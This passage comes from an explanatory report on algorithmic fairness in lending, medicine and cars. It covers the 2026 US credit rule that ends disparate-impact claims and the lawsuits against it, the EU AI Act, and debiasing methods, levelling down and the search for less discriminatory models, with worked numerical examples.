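The lender with the three-band score approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B when it accepts only the top band. That gap would probably satisfy the first step of a disparate-impact claim. The lender could reply that loans in the middle band lose money. If it then tried to protect itself by approving the middle band in B only, the gap would fall from 60 points to 20, but it would be refusing people in A whom it would have approved if they belonged to B. If the groups are racial, that is disparate treatment. Most methods of equalising error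 rates or approval rates carry the same legal risk.

A change that applies to everyone is much safer. Suppose rent records split the middle band into two halves, one with a 90% chance of repaying and the other with 30%. The lender approves the better half in both groups, which raises its approval rates to 85% for A and 40% for B. The gap is still 45 points, but nobody's race affected the decision on their application.

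Someone in A could still object that the lender looked for rent records because they would help B. The nearest Supreme Court precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 employment case. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates did much better than Black candidates. The court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. But the majority also wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. By analogy, a lender has a stronger legal defense if it compares models before using them than if it overrides a model's results afterwards, though it is unsettled how far the analogy holds for credit models.

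### The federal credit rule of April 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other attributes. Regulation B, which implements the act, had recognised disparate-impact claims since 1977 under the "effects test". On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule, effective 21 July, that removed the test and stated that the act does not allow such claims.

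Under CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral criterion now breaks the act only if a lender designed or applied it as a proxy with the intention of favouring or disfavouring a group. The bureau also deleted a warning that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could face an effects-test challenge. A lender that scores applicants by their college's default rate, as Earnest once did, would therefore be safe from a federal credit claim under this reading unless someone could prove intent. (Age is a partial exception to the ban on using protected attributes. The act lets a statistically sound scoring system consider it, as long as the system does not count old age against an applicant.)

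The rule also narrows what lenders may do deliberately to help a disadvantaged group. Regulation B used to let a for-profit lender set up a special programme for people who would otherwise probably not get credit, or would get it on worse terms, and define eligibility by race or sex. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, such programmes can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex.

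### The argument over the statute's wording

The bureau argues mainly from the wording of the credit act. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. It gave "central importance" to the act's phrase making it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. Those words refer to the result of an action and not only to its motive. The credit act has no similar phrase and prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and the other attributes, which the bureau reads as a reference to motive.

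The same Supreme Court decision weakens this argument because it also allowed disparate-impact claims under section 805(a) of the housing act, which covers home loans and, like the credit act, has no phrase about effects. The bureau replies that section 805 contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, while the exemptions in the credit act protect lenders from claims of intentional discrimination. But the bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after it first passed section 805.

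*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other organisations, sets out the critics' case. The Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the 1971 decision that created disparate-impact liability, and Congress had that decision in mind when it wrote the credit act. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. Bills that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997.

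The bureau answers that a committee report is not law and that Congress's failure to pass a bill proves little. It also disputes that the courts had settled the question. Two federal appeals courts had found, with little discussion of the act's wording, that it allows disparate-impact claims, but the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two other appeals courts had assumed that the act allows such claims without deciding the question. The critics' history is good evidence of what Congress expected in 1976, but the current Supreme Court gives more weight to a statute's words, so the bureau's position is stronger than fifty years of contrary practice would suggest.

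NFHA also warns that automated models can "bake in" past discrimination, and other critics add that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. This is a serious problem for claimants, because most of the faults described so far, such as a poor target or thin credit files, involve no intent. The bureau responds that disparate-impact liability burdens AI developers and could discourage models that would expand access to credit. It also argues that fear of liability pushes lenders to balance their results by race, which raises constitutional concerns. This argument applies much more to a lender that sets separate thresholds by race than to one that adds rent records for all applicants.

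### Lawsuits and the retreat of other agencies

NFHA and its co-plaintiffs sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. Besides arguing from the wording of the act, they object to the bureau's cost-benefit analysis, a 32-day comment period that included Thanksgiving, and the authority of the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought. The bureau points out that it still received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the rule.

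A second case began on 29 October in a federal court in Massachusetts. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations, according to the National Consumer Law Center's press release *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). They challenge the end of disparate-impact liability, the limits on special credit programmes, and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying, which now covers words and images but not, for example, a lender's choice of where to advertise.

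Neither case appears to have produced a decision on the rule yet. Judges will not have to defer to the bureau, because the Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024, so a court could accept a private disparate-impact claim even while the rule is in force. But the act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, so the claimant might win the legal argument and still recover nothing.

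Other federal agencies have taken the same side. The Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), a 12 June opinion, concludes that the act covers only intentional discrimination. The department wrote it to advise the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices many lenders that are not banks. On 7 August the FTC announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. It has also given up the theory that its general power over unfair business practices covers discrimination, which it could have used against companies that are not lenders. The FTC will still pursue disparate treatment under the credit act.

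### What still applies to lenders

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans, because an agency cannot overrule the Supreme Court's reading of a statute. Federal officials may decline to bring such cases, but borrowers and civil rights groups can sue. The act does not cover ordinary car loans or credit cards, so the April rule matters most for those.

State law fills part of the gap. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. On 17 September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that civil rights protections in lending, housing and healthcare remain enforceable (NFHA, 2026). A national lender may find it simpler to test one model against the strictest state's standard than to run a different model in each state.

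It is unclear how many lenders will keep testing. One commenter on the CFPB's proposal predicted little change at banks, since they still face state enforcement and private lawsuits. But BLDS and SolasAI, two consultancies that are plaintiffs in the first case, allege that they have already lost work as lenders adjust to the rule. Both sell fair-lending analysis, so they have a financial interest in the outcome, but they are also well placed to know whether they have lost contracts.

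Lenders that keep testing have less guidance than they wanted. Some asked the bureau to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own results. The bureau did not prohibit the practice, but it declined to add the confirmation to the regulation, saying that the subject needed more detail than a regulation should contain and that it had no authority over the other laws involved.

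### Decision tools in American medicine

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital. A 2024 rule under that section applies the prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers AI models as well as paper flowcharts and formulas such as the old kidney equation.

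Since May 2025, the rule has also required a clinic to make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use inputs that measure race, sex, age or another protected attribute, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule does not ban these inputs. A clinic could keep a cancer model that uses race to adjust for poorly recorded family histories, provided it had considered the risks.

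The duty to search for tools is poorly suited to catching the best-known case of bias. The cost-predicting tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a clinic could search its software for race inputs and never find it. A search for race inputs could also miss a heart-risk score that uses a zip code. The general prohibition still covers such tools, but it may be hard to enforce against unintended effects. Section 1557 borrows its enforcement from older civil rights laws, and in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that individuals cannot sue over unintended effects under the one that covers race. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether individuals can do so under the one that covers disability, as the CFPB notes in its own rule.

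In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity but not its section on decision tools, which appears to remain in force. However, federal enforcement against unintended disparities is unlikely for now. A presidential order of April 2025, quoted in the FTC's policy statement, directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and regulations "to the extent they include disparate-impact liability".

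### Colorado's repealed duty of care

Colorado came closest to creating a separate legal duty to prevent algorithmic bias. Its 2024 law would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. It covered important decisions in areas such as lending, healthcare, insurance, housing and employment. Companies using these systems would have had to assess their effects and offer people a way to appeal.

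The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then repealed it in May before it took effect. Its replacement, which starts in January 2027, focuses on disclosure.

Disclosure gives a refused applicant less than the old duty would have. If a lender tells applicants that an automated system helped to refuse them, each can check their own records for mistakes, but none can see whether the system refuses more good borrowers in one group than in another. Only the lender, or a regulator with access to its data, can make that comparison, and a duty to disclose the use of AI does not by itself require anyone to make it. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to the decisions.

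### The European Union

EU law makes a similar distinction to American law, between direct and indirect discrimination. A neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. This applies to lending whether or not the lender uses AI. Outside employment, the EU-wide rules on goods and services cover ethnic origin and sex but generally not age or disability.

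The AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. They must also use data that represent the relevant population well enough, check the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct those biases. A bank that uses a high-risk credit system must assess its likely effect on people's fundamental rights.

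The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028. Both dates may apply to a clinic, because the act lists emergency patient triage among the high-risk uses with the earlier date.

The act does not specify a fairness criterion or a maximum gap between groups. A bank could comply with the duty to check its data and still have to choose between equalised odds and sufficiency. If it set separate thresholds for each ethnic group, it would risk a claim of direct discrimination, much as an American lender would.

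Checking for ethnic bias also requires data that European firms seldom hold, because privacy law restricts the use of information about ethnic origin, health, religion and other sensitive matters. Article 4a, a recent addition to the AI Act, allows developers and users of AI systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first consider whether other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would be sufficient. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The article does not oblige customers to state their ethnic origin, so a bank may still get answers from only a small and unrepresentative group.

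A strict ban on using an attribute can raise prices for one group and lower them for another, as it does in insurance. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different prices from December 2012. Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of young men and young women, and car accidents cost it an average of €900 a year for each man and €500 for each woman. Before other costs and profit, the single price is €700, so women pay €200 more than their group's average claims and men pay €200 less. If many women then leave, the insurer has to raise the price.

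Insurers may still use a factor related to sex if it affects risk in its own right. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. This rule is harder to apply to a model with hundreds of inputs, because together they can reveal most customers' sex even if each has some plausible connection with accidents.

### Cars

The AI Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly to AI covered by the EU's vehicle-approval rules, but the Commission must take those duties into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Carmakers already have to fit emergency braking that detects pedestrians, but they do not have to show that it detects children as reliably as adults.

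American law is similar in this respect. The federal braking standard adopted in 2024, with an original deadline of September 2029, includes track tests with adult and child dummies. The child dummy runs out from behind parked cars, but only in the daylight tests. A car could therefore pass every test without anyone having measured whether it brakes for a child at night, when research detectors miss children most often. The table covers only a carmaker's vehicles because any loans it makes to customers fall under credit law.

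| Regime | Clinic | Lender | Carmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Find decision tools that use protected attributes, and make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination | Avoid disparate treatment and intentional proxies; for home loans, also justify practices with unequal effects | Meet vehicle safety standards, with no duty to compare miss rates by group |
| US state law | Follow state civil rights law; in Colorado, make any disclosures the new law requires from January 2027 | The same, including disparate-impact rules in some states | No general duty to compare miss rates by group |
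| EU law | Avoid direct and indirect discrimination; use systems that meet the AI Act from December 2027 (emergency triage) or August 2028 (medical devices) | Avoid direct and indirect discrimination; from December 2027, use credit scores whose data the provider has checked for bias, and assess their effect on rights | Fit pedestrian braking; AI Act duties apply only through future vehicle rules |

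## Correcting a system and counting the cost

A developer who has found a disparity and chosen a fairness criterion can change the target and the data, reweight the training cases, alter the training itself, or adjust the finished score. It makes sense to try these in order, because a better target or better data can make the system more useful to everyone, while the later remedies mostly move errors from one group to another. Replacing the cost target in the care-programme score cut Black patients' excess illness by 84%. Better data can also be necessary, since a lender cannot adjust for rent records it has never collected.

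Once an organisation has improved its target and data as much as it can, Chhun and colleagues suggest choosing a correction method based on how much of the system it controls. A bank that builds several models on one dataset can correct the data once for all of them. A bank that trains its own model can build the fairness criterion into training, and one that buys a finished model from a supplier can still adjust the model's scores.

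### Reweighting the training data

Kamiran and Calders proposed reweighting in 2012. It makes some past cases count more than others in training, so that group and outcome appear unrelated.

1. Count the cases in each combination of group and outcome.
2. Calculate how many there would be if both groups had the same outcome rate.
3. Divide the second number by the first to get the weight for each case:

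   weight = P(*G* = *g*) P(*Y* = *y*) / P(*G* = *g*, *Y* = *y*).

4. Train as usual, but multiply each case's error by its weight.

In the loan example, 130 of the 200 applicants, or 65%, would repay. At that rate, each group of 100 would have 65 good borrowers. Group A has 80, so each good borrower in A gets a weight of 65/80 = 0.81. Group B has 50, so each gets 65/50 = 1.3. Defaulters get a weight of 1.75 in A and 0.7 in B. In the weighted data, both groups repay 65% of the time.

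Reweighting achieves almost nothing if the model has only the three score bands as inputs. Its repayment estimates for the bands move from roughly 90%, 60% and 20% to 84%, 66% and 25%, and a lender with an 80% threshold still approves only the top band. Reweighting has a larger effect when the model can infer an applicant's group from other inputs. The model can then learn to estimate repayment in the middle band at 74% for group B and 41% for group A, although 60% repay in both. This narrows the gap between the groups by misstating the risks, so the lender can no longer read the scores as probabilities.

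### Training against an adversary

Adversarial debiasing, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two models together. The predictor estimates whether an applicant will repay, and the adversary predicts the applicant's group from that estimate.

1. The predictor scores a batch of past applicants.
2. The adversary guesses each applicant's group from the score, and training adjusts it to guess better.
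3. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce

   prediction error − *λ* × adversary's error.

4. The two steps repeat until neither model improves much.

The developer chooses *λ*. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, and higher values give up more accuracy to hide each applicant's group. With the three-band score, an adversary that guesses A for the top band and B for everyone else identifies the group of 80% of applicants correctly. A large *λ* pushes the two groups' scores together until the adversary does little better than the 50% expected by chance, which moves the system towards demographic parity. If the adversary also receives the true outcome, the same procedure moves the system towards equalised odds.

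The method appeals to lenders because the finished model does not need an applicant's race to produce a score. *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*, by the American online lender Upstart, presents the method as part of the company's search for fairer models. But a model that does not use race as an input can raise B's scores only through other inputs that indicate membership of B. It might add points for a southern postcode, which would also help members of A in the south and do nothing for members of B in the north.

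### Setting thresholds afterwards

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) presents a method that changes how a model's scores become decisions without changing the model itself. The method can be used for equalised odds and needs each past applicant's score, group and outcome.

1. For each group and each possible threshold, calculate the share of defaulters and the share of good borrowers whom the lender would approve. Plot the defaulters horizontally and the good borrowers vertically. The result is the group's ROC curve.
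2. Join neighbouring points with straight lines. A lottery between two thresholds can reach any point on the line between them.
3. Find the area that lies under every group's curve. The lender can achieve any pair of rates in that area for all groups.
4. Choose the point in the area where errors cost least in total.
5. Give each group the threshold, or the lottery between two thresholds, that reaches this point.

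For the three-band score, A's line from the origin to its top band (40% of defaulters, 90% of good borrowers) crosses B's line at 37.5% of defaulters and 84.4% of good borrowers, the same rates as the lottery in the earlier example. Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion. It requires only that the two groups' points be at the same height, meaning that good borrowers are approved at the same rate in both groups, so a lender with finely graded scores can meet it without a lottery.

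Hardt and colleagues prove that setting separate thresholds for each group loses nothing compared with retraining, provided the original score is the best possible prediction from the available data. If the score is close to the best, the loss is small. But they recommend the method only once the developer can no longer improve the inputs or collect more data. American lenders face a further obstacle, because separate thresholds by race would be disparate treatment.

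The method also cannot account for why a score differs between groups. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with identical scores, groups and outcomes. In one, the score uses a stand-in for race, such as the language people speak at home, and the correction removes its influence. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which does determine who repays, and the correction has to add points by race. Many people would welcome the first correction and object to the second.

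### The price of approving B's middle band

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 unit and a default loses it 4, the same ratio as $500 to $2,000. If the lender approves only the top band, it gains 72 − 4 × 8 = 40 units on group A and 18 − 4 × 2 = 10 on group B.

If the lender also approves group B's middle band, as in the earlier example, 24 of the 40 extra borrowers repay and 16 default. The extra loans lose 4 × 16 − 24 = 40, so the gain of 10 on group B becomes a loss of 30. The lender's total gain falls from 50 to 10.

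To recover the 40 from its customers, the lender would need 0.35 more from each of the 114 who repay, or $675 instead of $500. Safe borrowers in both groups would then pay for the correction. Charging only B's borrowers would nearly double what each pays, which would defeat the purpose and, if the groups are racial, break the law. The 16 people who default are also harmed in ways that do not appear in the lender's accounts.

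If the lender bears the cost instead, it has an incentive to improve its predictions, as Hardt and colleagues intended. It could buy rent records, which in the earlier example identified a safer half of the middle band. Approving that half in both groups adds 25 loans that earn 12.5 on average, so the lender gains if the records cost less than that.

But suppose no better information exists, and the middle band is risky because its members have insecure jobs. The lender loses 30 on group B however hard it works, and its cheapest response is to stop attracting applicants from group B, for instance by closing branches. Fairness criteria do not prevent this, because they cover only people who apply. If a government has decided that the extra loans do enough good to justify the defaults, a public guarantee is a better way to pay for them.

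Fairness criteria reduce profit less with real credit scores than in the three-band example. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American scores from 2003, covering four racial groups, and assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the highest possible profit. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalised odds costs more than equal opportunity because the lender may not use the score's greater accuracy for White borrowers and must classify every group as inaccurately as the one whose repayment the score predicts worst.

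These percentages are a rough guide at best. The data count defaults on any of a person's accounts, and at the usual cut-off for a prime loan, these are about nine times as common as defaults on the new loan itself. The percentages also measure only the lender's profit.

### Closing a gap by serving one group worse

In the three-band example, the cheapest way for the lender to satisfy equal opportunity helps no applicant. The lender has to approve the same share of good borrowers in both groups. Raising B's share above its current 36% would mean making loans that lose money in B's middle band, so it is cheaper to cut A's share to 36% by approving a random 32 of the 80 people in A's top band. This closes the 54-point gap, but about 43 good borrowers in A lose their loans and no decision in B changes.

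| Policy | Good borrowers approved in A, B | Defaults | Lender's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top band only | 90%, 36% | 10 | 50 |
| Cheapest equal opportunity | 36%, 36% | 5 | 26 |
| Equalised odds by lottery | 84%, 84% | 26 | 5 |
| Top band in A, top two in B | 90%, 84% | 26 | 10 |
| Top band plus rent records, both groups | 96%, 72% | 12.5 | 62.5, before paying for the records |

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. The term covers only losses to the better-served group that were not needed to help the other group. If a care programme has 100 places, giving more of them to one group necessarily leaves fewer for the other, so that loss is not levelling down.

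Their main example is cancer screening. Suppose a system catches 90 of 100 cancers in White patients and 70 of 100 in Black patients. The hospital lowers the threshold for Black patients until the system catches 80, and lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. The hospital can still close the remaining gap by raising the threshold for White patients until the system misses 10 more of their cancers, but this change would not help any Black patient.

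This can happen without anyone intending it. Software for enforcing fairness usually searches for the most accurate model that keeps the gap between groups small enough. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the model is unsure about the person, so the software changes uncertain cases in both groups, upwards in one and downwards in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found both upward and downward changes each time, including with reweighting. They also cite a study of image classifiers by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap but lowered the average detection rate in every group.

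An auditor who sees only the size of the gap cannot detect levelling down, so the report has to give each group's rates before and after the correction. The auditor can then restore the better-served group's old threshold and run the system again. If the other group's results do not change, the better-served group's loss did not help them. The report should also give before-and-after rates for attributes that the developer did not correct for, because, as Chhun and colleagues warn, a correction for sex can make a model less fair by age.

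To avoid the problem, Mittelstadt and colleagues replace the requirement of equal rates with a minimum. Every group's rate must satisfy

rate ≥ *m*,

and lowering a group that is already above *m* does nothing to meet it. With *m* set at 84% of good borrowers, the lender in the table approves B's middle band and leaves A alone. In a demonstration on income data, the team raised women's rate of positive decisions to match men's without changing any decision about a man.

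A minimum usually reduces accuracy more than an equal-rates rule that achieves the same gap, and someone has to choose *m*. The demonstration also used training data, so it does not show how well the rates would hold for new people. In lending, a high minimum can hurt those it is meant to help, because more approvals in B lead to more defaults there. A high minimum is much safer in screening, where the drawback of a higher detection rate is more follow-up tests.

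Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes serve a purpose. Benton County in Oregon once suspended all marriage licences while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and the couples' supporters welcomed this as pressure for change. A developer could similarly hold back a model that works well only for the majority. This makes sense as a temporary step towards a better model, but a hospital that quietly misses more cancers in one group puts no pressure on anyone to build one.

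### Threshold correction in eight evaluations

Narla (September 2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested Fairlearn's version of the threshold method on 21 combinations of model and dataset. The data covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, healthcare and education, and also included a set of benchmark data. The main measure is the gap between the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions among the groups, which demographic parity requires to be zero.

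The correction helped most where the gap was large. It narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations where it started above 20 percentage points. On records of law students, it cut the gap in predicted bar-exam passes from between 33 and 35 points to between 1 and 3. Where the gap started below 5 points, the correction widened it in 3 of 4 cases.

Most of the failures at the top end came from how the study measured the gap. The criminal justice test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a few people could determine the result. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap narrowed for all six models on the criminal justice and income data. For one income model, an apparent rise from 30 to 37 points became a fall from 30 to 8.

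The remaining failure arose instead because Narla had chosen the thresholds on the same records that trained the models. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores on them are a poor guide to its scores on new cases. On the education data, the forest's gap rose from 24 points to 36. With thresholds chosen on records not used to train the forest, the gap fell to 1 point. Anyone using the method should therefore set aside separate data for choosing the thresholds.

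The count of 3 in 4 is weaker evidence of harm at the low end than it appears. The four cases come from two datasets, and the largest increase was from 0.9 to 3.1 points, for farm loans to different types of business. A gap that starts near zero has little room to shrink, so chance will often widen it. The 14 large-gap cases are not all independent either, because two of the eight evaluations use the same law school data. Counting those data once leaves 6 successes in 11 or 7 in 12.

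A good fairness ratio can accompany a bad result, as it did in one consumer-loan model. Before the correction, the model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction brought that ratio to 0.97, where 1 is perfect equality. But it also raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from less than 4% overall to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% actually defaulted. A lender that refused everyone the model flagged would have equalised the groups by turning away ten times as many people.

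Narla points out that the fairness rule may not have caused all of this. The original models used a standard cut-off, while the corrected ones used thresholds that weighted accuracy on defaulters and on good borrowers equally. That change alone would increase predicted defaults. The study did not test the change in thresholds separately, so its figures for lost accuracy, which reach 16 points on the law school data, also combine the effects of the thresholds and the fairness rule.

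### Equally accurate models with different gaps

All the costs so far rest on the assumption that the lender starts from the best model it could have built. Chhun and colleagues describe a dispute over whether making such a model fairer must reduce its accuracy. Some researchers consider the trade-off unavoidable when groups differ in risk, while others think it often results from avoidable design choices.

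Model multiplicity, the existence of equally accurate models that make different decisions, supports the second view. Suppose two models each make 20 mistakes on 200 applicants, all of them refusals of good borrowers. One model refuses 5 in A and 15 in B, and the other refuses 10 in each. The gap in approval rates is 10 points smaller with the second model. Such pairs are common because many applicants are close to the threshold, and an arbitrary detail of training, such as the starting random numbers, can decide which side they fall on.

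A developer who trains only one model will not know which kind it is. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that multiplicity is therefore a reason to require companies to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives. The credit rule of April 2026 weakened the federal basis for such a duty, except for home loans.

In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) treat the search for a less discriminatory model as an optimisation problem. The lender sets the highest false positive and false negative rates it can accept, and the program looks for the model with the smallest disparity within those limits. Disparity can be measured, for example, as the largest gap between groups' false negative rates. For simple scoring formulas that add up weighted inputs, a solver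 that runs to completion either finds a less discriminatory model within those limits or proves that none exists for those data. On consumer finance datasets, they found that ordinary model development could lead to unnecessary discrimination. However, the proof covers only one type of formula and one dataset, so a more flexible model might still do better, and an improvement might disappear with new applicants.

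Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that testing an algorithm on existing data can be badly misleading. For example, a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the lender's old records and everyone in its new ones is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but it is useless for assessing future applicants. They conclude that a court should ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, which requires judging how complicated it is and how much data supports it.

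Laufer and colleagues also examine two excuses a company might offer. One is that no fairer model could be as accurate. In the loan example, a lender that knew exactly who would repay could earn 130. If it also had to approve equal shares of both groups, it could approve 50 good borrowers in each and earn 100. Their theorem implies that a lender earning less than 100 cannot claim that equal approval rates are mathematically impossible without reducing its earnings. This lender earns 50, so it cannot use that excuse.

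That result offers little help in building the fairer model, because it relies on knowing who will repay. If the lender has only the three-band score, the best policy with equal approval rates approves 20 people in each group and earns 20. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives in their theorem may not be available in practice.

The other excuse is that the search would take too long. Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. It is like choosing coins from a huge pile to make an exact sum. Getting very close is much easier, and Laufer and colleagues prove that a company with full knowledge of its applicants can do so efficiently. A company that has come close faces little risk under a rule that counts only significant improvements.

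In their experiments, they used the simplest possible search. They retrained models up to 100 times on random samples of the data or with different random numbers, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on a second set of data, and tested it on a third. On a standard dataset for predicting high incomes, the chosen model's gap was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average model's. Random forests also became slightly more useful by the team's measure, while logistic regression, a simpler model, became less useful. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

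Even when the search worked, it often missed the best candidate. On the income data, the model it chose had the smallest gap on new cases between 30% and 73% of the time. A company that searches honestly will therefore reject some models that later turn out to be fairer, and Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing it for that.

A gap can also shrink through levelling down, where a model becomes less accurate for the better-served group. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* rules this out by requiring any alternative to be at least as accurate as the lender's model for every group. It also provides a statistical test that assumes no such alternative exists unless the data show otherwise. With little data, the test may miss a better alternative, so failing to find one does not prove that the lender's model is the best available.

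### How much accuracy an alternative may give up

Few alternative models perform exactly as well as the original, so lenders have to decide how much loss of performance to accept. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people who work in or around fair lending, found that companies search for alternatives in very different ways. Some build thousands of candidates and pick the fairest of those that perform within 1–2% of the best. Interviewees complained that regulators had given them no concrete measures to follow.

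*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three tolerances common in practice. A lender may accept an alternative that performs within one or two percentage points of its model, falls inside the confidence interval for that model's performance, or at least beats the lender's previous model.

Upstart and the independent monitor of its fair-lending practices disagreed over how much accuracy a less discriminatory model could lose and still count as a real alternative. Black et al. (2024) use the monitorship as a case study of the legal implications of multiplicity. A lender can fairly say that every lost point of accuracy costs money, but its measure of accuracy is uncertain. A difference too small to measure reliably is a poor reason to keep a model that rejects more people in one group.

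The confidence interval is a flawed standard because its width depends on the number of test cases. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the 95% interval is about 1.2 points either way with 2,500 test cases and 0.12 points with 250,000. An alternative that is half a point less accurate would fall within the first interval but outside the second. A lender could avoid the duty to switch just by testing on more data.

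Another problem with a fixed tolerance in accuracy is that some mistakes cost more than others. On 100,000 applications, one percentage point of accuracy is 1,000 decisions. At the rates in the loan example, the lender would lose $500,000 by refusing 1,000 more good borrowers, but $2 million by approving 1,000 more defaulters. A tolerance set in money would account for this difference and show the lender, a court and the applicants what each point of reduced disparity costs.

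## Checking the system after deployment

A system that treats groups fairly in testing can stop doing so after deployment. The people it assesses may differ from those in the training data, which is called distribution shift. Its decisions can also change people's circumstances, and staff may follow its advice more closely for one group than for another.

### X-ray models in new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether fairness in one hospital carries over to others. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starts. They then tested the models on five other X-ray collections from the United States,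 Spain and Vietnam.

Yang and colleagues measured how much a model had learned about demographics by freezing all but its last layer and retraining that layer to predict an attribute such as race. Models that contained more demographic information tended to have larger error gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that recognise healthy X-rays, and 0.59 for sex in models that detect a collapsed lung. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can contain this information without using it, so the correlation doesn't prove that the information caused the gaps. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, found a similar pattern. When they rotated, stretched and warped the training images, their models learned less about demographics, and disparities in error rates shrank by 5% for race and 22% for sex.

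In the Boston data, miss rates for an enlarged heart initially differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80. Two standard corrections, reweighting and adversarial training, could each close that gap with little loss of AUC. But among models that recognise healthy X-rays, those with smaller error gaps had larger calibration gaps, which is consistent with the impossibility proofs.

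A model's overall accuracy in Boston was a good guide to its accuracy elsewhere, but its fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between the fairness gap between age groups in Boston and the same gap elsewhere was 0.98. For a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50. It was positive but weak in 3 of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, and negative in 5, where the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

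A gap between men's and women's error rates can appear when a model moves to a new site. One model wrongly labelled sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate at Stanford, where it was trained. In Boston, that error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher than at Stanford for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

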